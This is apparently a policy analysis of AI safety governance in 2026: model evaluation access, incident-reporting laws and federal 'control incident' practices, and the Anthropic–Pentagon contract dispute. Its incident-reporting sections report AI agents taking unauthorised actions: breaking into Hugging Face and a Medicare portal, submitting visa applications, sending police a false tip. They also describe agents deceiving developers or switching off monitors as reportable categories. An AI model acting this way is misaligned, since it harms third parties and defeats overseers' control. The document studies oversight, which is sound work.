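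The international network moves faster because its members don't have to produce anything binding. Institutes from several countries have run the same tests on the same models to learn why results differ between laboratories and languages. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the network's reflections on where there is consensus about evaluation and which questions remain open. In April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain would publish best practice for evaluations at the network's July meeting. Downing Street said in December that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Other governments could copy these standards into law, but neither the network nor the G20 can make a developer follow them.

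Software may have done more than any of these documents to make testing consistent. UK AISI publishes a free program called Inspect for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Testers who use the same program can more easily repeat each other's work. Using Inspect is voluntary, but it saves testers work, so it needs less enforcement than a rule that gives them more to do.

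### Records that would settle the question

Neither side can prove its case from the Mythos 5.1 episode, which involved one model and a government that may have put pressure on its developer. A public register of access would provide better evidence. For each major model, a safety body would record when it asked for and got access, and how many working days it had before release. It would also record the version, the state of the safeguards and the information it received about training. If it didn't get access, it would record whether the developer or a government had refused.

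Judging whether voluntary access is dependable would require knowing which models were refused, as well as how many. If a safety body tested 18 of the 20 most important models in a year, but the two it missed were the best at hacking, the critics would be right despite the 90% success rate. Refusals that were rare and had little to do with how dangerous a model was would support the voluntary approach. The register should also show whether companies become less cooperative after a safety body publishes a bad result.

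The EU could provide the comparison. UK AISI and the AI Office will sometimes want to test the same model, one by agreement and the other with legal powers. If UK AISI regularly got the model earlier and with fewer safeguards, this would be strong evidence that access based on trust works better than access required by law. The comparison would be imperfect, because a company might give UK AISI more access if it expected a legal demand from the AI Office. It also can't begin until the Commission first uses its power to evaluate a model.

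Governments publish too little for anyone to build such a register. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and that in August Congress began asking why. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the White House's testing framework, which was confidential at the time.

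Some secrecy is reasonable before a launch, because the existence of an unreleased model is commercially valuable information, but it is much harder to justify afterwards. A safety body could publish each entry six months after the model's release and leave out any detail that would help an attacker. Companies with a good record would have little reason to object, and a testing agreement could require publication without any new law.

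## Incident reporting: whether companies report without a legal duty

A safety body can't learn from pre-release tests what a model does after release, or what an unreleased model does on its developer's own computers, which is where the break-ins of summer 2026 began. Governments hear about such events from the developer, the victim or the press.

People who want a reporting law expect that, without one, companies will report late, leave out embarrassing details and keep quiet about anything outsiders haven't noticed. Others expect the threat of punishment to silence companies, so they would start with reporting protection, which is a promise by officials not to use a report to punish whoever made it, or to limit such use.

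Both sides assume that a company weighs the cost of reporting against the risk of exposure. Suppose it reports an incident if

r < qL

where r is the cost of reporting (lawsuits, lost customers, an investigation), q the chance that outsiders discover the incident anyway, and L the cost to the company if they discover that it kept quiet. With invented figures of $20 million for r, 0.25 for q and $40 million for L, the company stays silent, because $20 million is more than $10 million. A $1 million fine for failing to report would raise qL to only $10.25 million. A $600 million fine would raise it to $160 million, and the company would report. So would a company with no fine to fear if reporting protection cut r to $8 million, or if victims became good enough at spotting intrusions to push q above one half.

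The formula applies only to a company that knows about the incident. In several of the 2026 cases, the developer didn't know for weeks.

### What companies must report, and when

The table compares two state laws and the EU's rules with the practices that American federal agencies recommend.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | US federal practices |
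|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | Control incidents and near misses |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | CAISSI and the NSA |
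| By when | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally 72 hours | No fixed deadline |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | The office publishes its own annual reports | Depends on what the company and the agencies agree |
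| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns of it. Under the EU's Code, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that its model was involved. The first report can therefore be short, but the company must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovery. Under both regimes, a developer that checks its logs carelessly gets more time than one that checks them every night, unless the law separately requires good monitoring.

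California's narrow definition covers four kinds of event: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An agent that entered a stranger's server and hurt nobody would qualify only under the last category, if at all. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law without telling the state about most of the summer's incidents.

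The federal definition is much broader and does not require anyone to be harmed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples from the document that involve no hacking, such as an agent that contacts outsiders or moves money without permission. A near miss is an event with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

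The joint document counts only "uninstructed" actions as control incidents, which excludes some serious events. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, though the developer may still have to report it as an ordinary cyberattack. The NSA, which helped write the document, defines control incidents differently in its own announcement, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that switched off its monitor inside a sealed test environment would fit the joint document's definition but arguably not the NSA's. A company deciding what to report would do better to follow the joint document.

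Three of the ten practices concern reporting. A developer should tell the owners of all systems its agent compromised or exploited, including any it only passed through to reach its target. The developer should meet any legal duties, then voluntarily give CAISSI and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. It should also tell the public where appropriate. These practices fill a gap, since none of the schemes for graded engagement ensured that the victim would be told.

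A state could give federal guidance more force. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose to follow the federal requirements would then break state law if it ignored them. The ten practices probably wouldn't qualify as they stand, because they set no deadline.

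### How late the 2026 reports were

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. Hugging Face had already found the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July.

A US State Department official said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one visa application through a public form in May and 19 more in August, and that Anthropic told the department on 8 October (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department had processed none of the applications, and the official said its systems were not compromised.

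TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives the interval for the Australian case and two others. Its author co-founded Mitiga, a security company that could gain from concern about AI agents. However, the intervals are easy to check against the companies' and governments' statements.

| Incident | When it happened | What ended the interval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
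| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers | 7–9 days |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI notified Australia in September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's model and a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic detected it | 72 days |
| Anthropic's model and the first US visa application | May | Anthropic told the State Department | 130–160 days |
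| Anthropic's model and the other 19 applications | August | Anthropic told the State Department | 38–68 days |
| Google's Gemini and an outside system | May | Google confirmed it | About four months |

The visa figures are ranges because the official gave months rather than days.

All but the first of these delays are far longer than the 15 days California allows after discovery, but they combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to report it. Only the reporting time is good evidence about willingness to report. If Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, a law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have applied only from day 72, and the police could have received a report in the eleventh week that was still on time. The 84 days in the Australian case also include the time OpenAI took to notice.

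The delays may also make the companies look worse than a company that never searched its old logs, even though such searches are useful. The attack on Hugging Face gave every developer a reason to search, and any old incidents found this way are reported long after they happened.

The table also has an error in the other direction, because it leaves out undisclosed incidents, which have the longest delays of all. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the incident. According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations that the models targeted never noticed. They couldn't have reported anything, so the public record of those cases depends on the developer.

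Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He puts the true number at probably above 80, based on his tally of company reports and other documented cases. The gap may partly reflect how he counts, since one account can describe several actions. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

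Some reports were also incomplete. Anthropic published an account of several incidents on 9 October without naming the systems involved. It had told the victim, the State Department, the day before. Withholding a victim's name can protect it from copycats, but it also meant that other organisations with similar web forms learned less than they might have.

Supporters of a reporting law can cite these cases as evidence that voluntary reports come late, but the cases are weaker evidence that a law would have made them prompt. The visa applications would hardly count as a critical safety incident in California, and they fit the EU's list of serious harms poorly. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The attack on Hugging Face is the best test, because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code and had duties under the Act from August 2025. If OpenAI had treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity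 breach, the Code would have given it until 25 July to send a first report. The EU duty did produce reports, but the Commission learned of some cases from the press. This may be partly because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duty until August 2026.

Fear of punishment did not stop Anthropic from disclosing the visa applications. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI laboratories. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 September several senators from both parties pushed to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Anthropic made its disclosure eight days later. Fear may still have affected what the company reported, and nobody can count the reports that fear prevented.

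### An American obligation without a penalty

The White House reacted to Anthropic's disclosure within a day. In a statement to Axios, which Aydogan summarises, the Super Intelligence Force called disclosing and fixing incidents a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The Force also has no statutory authority, so ignoring the statement would probably not in itself break any law.

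A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices and called them voluntary. That is compatible with the statement of 9 October. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, pointed to the visa incident on 17 October as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting. If officials were still considering a mandate, the 9 October statement had not created one, and was closer to a warning from people who could make trouble for a company in other ways.

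Clayton gave developers reason to worry about those other ways. He said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also wanted the dialogue between government and industry to be "candid and comprehensive". These remarks are in tension, because a company that gives a candid account of what its product did also provides evidence of what it is responsible for.

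Other officials added to the legal risk. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, said it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to apply existing criminal and civil law to developers, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts in the same article doubted that this would be easy, since legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's own task force will organise the department's criminal and civil AI cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures.

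That guidance could encourage or discourage reporting. Prosecutors in other fields sometimes treat a company more leniently if it reports its own offence, and the Justice Department could promise AI developers the same. If the guidance offered no leniency for reporting, a company worried about prosecution would be safest writing down as little as possible.

Lawyers are already giving advice of this kind. The National Law Review article notes that the ten practices do not address legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers out of an opponent's hands. It recommends that companies, where appropriate, have a lawyer direct their investigations and their reports on what went wrong. It also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. A company that ignored the reporting practices might then have to explain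 why to a court, which gives the practices some indirect force. But the advice about privilege is perhaps the best concrete evidence that fear of liability affects what companies record, even before they decide what to tell the government.

A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The bill would cover only companies that sell to the military, but that probably includes several of the most important developers.

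### Who would benefit from the 12 months of relief

The Force met again on 12 November and appeared to change its position, urging federal agencies to be more lenient with companies over cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months. Reports differ on which companies it meant.

Bloomberg, citing an unnamed administration official, reported that the relief was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Bloomberg's account described a shift from threatening developers in October to offering them incentives. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, wrote instead that agencies should avoid enforcement against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

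The Force's statement of 13 November supports Geller. He quotes it as referring to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes a company under attack, not a developer whose agent attacked someone else. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the reasoning that "prior standards for taking regulatory action in response to cyber incidents may be outdated" and that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting. Uren also takes the beneficiaries to be victims of AI-powered attacks.

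According to Reuters, the Force discussed two separate subjects at the meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Officials also discussed how banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. An official who described both in one conversation could easily have left the mistaken impression that the legal relief applied to developers.

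The relief therefore covers companies that suffer attacks. Bloomberg's source was partly right, since an AI developer would qualify if hackers broke into its own systems. But in a case like July's, the relief could help Hugging Face but not OpenAI. The shift from October was also smaller than Bloomberg suggested, because the Force never promised leniency to a developer whose agent causes the damage.

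The promise is limited even for victims, because the Force only made a recommendation and each agency decides whether to follow it. It also doesn't stop customers from suing or state attorneys general from investigating. Uren thinks leniency makes sense in the short term, because it would be perverse to punish a company for security settings that were appropriate a year earlier. He would also like a policy that pushes companies to adapt, for example by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI in their own defence.

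Relief for victims could still improve reporting about developers. Hugging Face disclosed July's attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and a hospital or bank that can speak freely may expose the next one. More reports from victims would raise q, the chance in the formula that a silent developer gets caught. But victims can report only what they notice, and some of the summer's victims noticed nothing. Companies also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain defensive monitoring from claims under wiretapping and surveillance law. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, victims would lose legal protection for some of the monitoring that lets them spot an intruder, even if regulators treated them more leniently.

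### Aviation's protected reports

Supporters of reporting protection most often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The system followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

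The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, first tried to collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes itself. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with this information. NASA took over the job because it had technical knowledge and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member who sees or causes a dangerous situation sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the person, send back a stamped slip as proof of the report, and put the anonymous version in a public database. If analysts see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the people who can fix it.

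FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish the reporter, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The agency can still record a violation it discovers by other means, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the violation within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and not shown that the pilot was unqualified. NASA has received well over a million reports.

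The experience of the FAA and NASA is good evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports and that a promise from a trustworthy body can overcome that fear. Both agencies asked the same people for much the same information, and the important difference was who would hold it.

American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. A voluntary report to NASA gives no protection in the case of an accident, but its protection in other cases encourages people to report near misses, which are far more common. Because the voluntary system works alongside a legal duty, it is not evidence that voluntary reporting can replace one. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have a legal duty to report an agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems and could make a protected report about one that tried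 and failed.

Several features of the aviation system would be hard to copy, including anonymity, which works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a reader who knew that an agent had escaped during a large cyber evaluation in July could quickly guess the developer. Removing developers' names before sharing some reports, as Kolt and colleagues propose, would therefore help less in AI than in aviation.

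Pilots also have different reasons from AI developers to fear reporting an incident. They can lose their licence, and with it their livelihood, but the FAA can promise not to take it away. A large developer fears lawsuits, angry customers and a falling valuation at least as much as it fears a regulator, and no agency can promise it protection from all of them. Congress could limit the use of incident reports in lawsuits, but that would deprive victims of evidence.

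A third difficulty is that a company may not learn of an incident quickly, whereas a pilot who descends too low usually finds out within seconds. The ten-day limit also allows for someone who learns of a violation late, but that would do little to help a company that takes 72 days to discover that its agent sent the police a false tip.

As potential reporters of incidents, individual engineers resemble pilots more closely than companies do. An engineer may see that a monitor was switched off or that a colleague dismissed an alarm, and the larger developers have enough engineers for anonymous reporting to work. California already forbids large developers from punishing employees who raise certain safety concerns, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous tips. Neither rewards people for reporting their own mistakes, as NASA's reporting program for pilots does.

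CAISSI most resembles NASA, because it has technical staff and cannot fine anyone. The federal practices call for developers to send voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA. But neither agency has promised anything like the FAA's rule, and CAISSI's officials reportedly answer informally to the White House, where other officials have been promising enforcement. A developer could reasonably want a written limit on who else sees its report.

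### Britain's cyber security bill

Britain has no reporting law specific to AI, but the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 that could be used to create one. As introduced, the bill would require operators of essential services, large data centres and certain IT providers to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The reports would go to the regulator for their sector and to the National Cyber Security Centre.

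The bill puts these duties on the organisation whose network is affected. A hospital trust would report that an AI agent had got into its records, but the agent's developer would have no duty to report unless it also ran a regulated service such as a data centre. An amendment to cover AI developers would therefore need to add them to the list, define an incident by what the model did, as the American agencies have, and set the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of the incident.

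A British amendment would also have to specify whether testers count as operators. The 19 unauthorised actions of July 2026 happened during UK AISI's tests. A duty that applied only to developers would leave out such incidents, since the developer might not see the institute's logs. The American practices avoid this problem because they are addressed to anyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents. Britain could do the same, though a government may be slow to impose a reporting deadline on itself.

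A reporting duty would be harder to enforce against foreign developers, but it would be easier for them to comply with than a duty to hand over models. A company that sells in Britain could send the British government a short notice without revealing trade secrets or asking the US government for permission to share a model.

### What better records would show

The dispute is partly about dates that somebody already has. A public record of each incident would need at least five: when the agent acted, when the developer first had evidence of it, when the developer understood what had happened, when it told the victim, and when it told the government. The record would also need to include who found the incident and whether any law required a report. The developer's own account can't reliably supply all of this. Mitiga's co-founder recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim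 and relying on the logs of the system it entered, which the agent has had less opportunity to alter. Those logs would also provide independent evidence of when the agent acted.

With such a record, a researcher could compare how quickly the same company reports incidents covered by a law and similar incidents that aren't. If OpenAI reported the first kind three days after discovering them and the second kind after 40 days, that would be strong evidence for a legal duty. If the legally required reports came quickly but left out the cause, while voluntary reports usually explained it, the case for protection would be stronger.

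From January 2027, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will apply to many of the companies that already have 15 days to report in California. The two laws define incidents in much the same way, which allows a rough comparison. If reports start arriving within three days, the shorter deadline works, at least for severe incidents. Such incidents may be rare, so the comparison could take years. The 12 months of relief for victims will offer another test if agencies count the reports they receive before and after November 2026.

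Ecologists estimate the size of a population they can't fully see by comparing two independent samples, and the same method can estimate how many incidents developers leave unreported. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year. Victims and outside researchers, who haven't seen those reports, find 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The developers reported 8 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If that rate holds for all incidents, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75, and developers left about 45 unreported.

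The estimate is probably too low, because widely noticed incidents are likely to appear on both lists and little-noticed ones on neither. The method also requires victims to keep their own list, and most don't know they should. Even so, if the reporting rate rose after a law took effect, that would show that the law drew out more reports. If the rate fell after a large fine, that would support the concern that fear of penalties discourages reporting.

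NIST has begun some preparatory work on AI incidents. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it held a workshop for more than 400 people in May 2026 and published the findings on 2 November. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's main guide to incident response. One part would cover cyberattacks that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to study what technical evidence and context companies should share.

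If that work produced a standard form with the five dates, reports to the EU, California, New York and the US federal government would be comparable. Companies would also save time by filling in one form instead of four. NIST can't make anyone use the form, but the EU and the two states could adopt it for the reports they already require.

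## Military use: whether a customer can also be an overseer

Some people see defence contracts as a government's strongest means of setting safety conditions. NIST can't make a developer fill in an incident form, but an army could make the form a condition of payment. The armed forces can also demand tests, security measures and reports before they buy a model, and stop paying if the developer falls short. Others think a government that needs a model to fight a war can't judge the model's safety impartially. It might play down faults in a model it relies on, or treat the developer's safety limits as defects.

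Most of the public evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which put emails and contract terms in front of judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the department now also calls itself the Department of War, and most of the court papers use that name.

### How a defence contract governs a model

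Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's arrangement in her 27 August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Many of the technical details come from an Anthropic executive whose statement the government did not rebut.

From March 2025, Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version of its model, through partner companies' platforms. The department's security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and officials separately approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified work in the cloud. These approvals mainly concerned information security, so they provided little evidence about whether the model itself might do something dangerous.

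The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon choose and attack people without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read them, and the monitoring system couldn't block anything.

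Before the department used a new Claude model, its own testers and the cloud providers checked how the model responded to prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic answered their questions but did not run or supervise the tests. Once the model was in use, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. It could change the model's trained behaviour only by supplying a replacement, which the department could test before accepting.

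The customer was therefore largely responsible for auditing itself. An inspector general or a congressional committee could investigate how the department used Claude, but Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a partner or the press. CAISI can test models in classified settings, but it has no authority over what the armed forces do with them.

### From the 2025 contracts to "any lawful use"

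Developers had begun to relax their rules on military work before the dispute. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In the summer of 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's contract was for two years, and the company's two prohibitions applied from the start.

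That autumn, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic on 27 February. By early May, MeriTalk was reporting recent Pentagon deals with major technology companies, without giving their terms.

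Under the new wording, the law replaces the developer's policy as the outer limit on how the department uses a model. This constrains the department less than it might seem to, because its own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and few people can challenge their decisions about secret uses.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not drop the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering.

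Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers. A few analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost everyone. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

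The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's prohibitions would rarely have restricted the department in ordinary cases. The disagreement was over who would decide borderline cases.

The department's best example came from Michael's court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for that permission. Judge Lin interpreted the reported statement as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. The two sides could also have agreed on exceptions in advance,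 though they could hardly have foreseen every emergency.

They still disagree about what the terms allowed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic bars customers from using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the conservative site RedState's report on a later court ruling, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Michael may have meant the ordinary commercial terms, but outsiders can't tell without the full contract.

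### An ultimatum and two court rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model without its restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

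Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported this wider ban.

The following Monday, Michael wrote the official risk assessment, a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write this assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a deal and said, "I think we are very close here."

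The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two different courts. The table compares the rulings, and its account of the second is based on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
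| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must mean harm | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Required steps that the department skipped | They could have changed the outcome | Harmless error |
| Result | The court barred the department from enforcing the designation | The designation stands |

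The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

Its September ruling depended on the word "manipulate" in the law, which covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this deliberately when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if it has "noble intentions". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could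 supply updates.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The refusal seems to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also examined a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. If the appeals court meant the same operation, Anthropic's statement is weak evidence too.

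Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest lawmakers had other threats in mind.

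On 18 November the government opposed the request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

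Until then, the department can exclude Claude under one statute but not the other. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but claimed that its agreement protected much the same limits as Anthropic's. It published extracts from the agreement on 28 February 2026 and, after criticism, announced stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. The table compares these extracts with the terms under which Anthropic had been supplying Claude Gov.

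| | Anthropic, before March 2026 | OpenAI, as published by early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The uses that Anthropic's policy for the department permits | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
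| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms, out of Anthropic's reach | In the cloud only, not on drones or other devices |
| Who controls the safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but can't change it after deployment | OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them |
| What the developer can see | Nothing directly | Security-cleared OpenAI staff take part and can check for violations |

OpenAI's surveillance clause directly addresses the purchase of commercial data, one of the main gaps in the law. Its weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the customer's own policy. The department's 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons if their design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department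 couldn't loosen the limit later by changing its policy. Outsiders can't confirm this without the full contract.

OpenAI's terms seem easier to enforce, because the company can watch for violations and Anthropic couldn't. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's reported safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day it announced its deal, but there is good reason to doubt the safeguards, because a filter might detect a request to track a list of people but can't easily determine whether a judge authorised the tracking.

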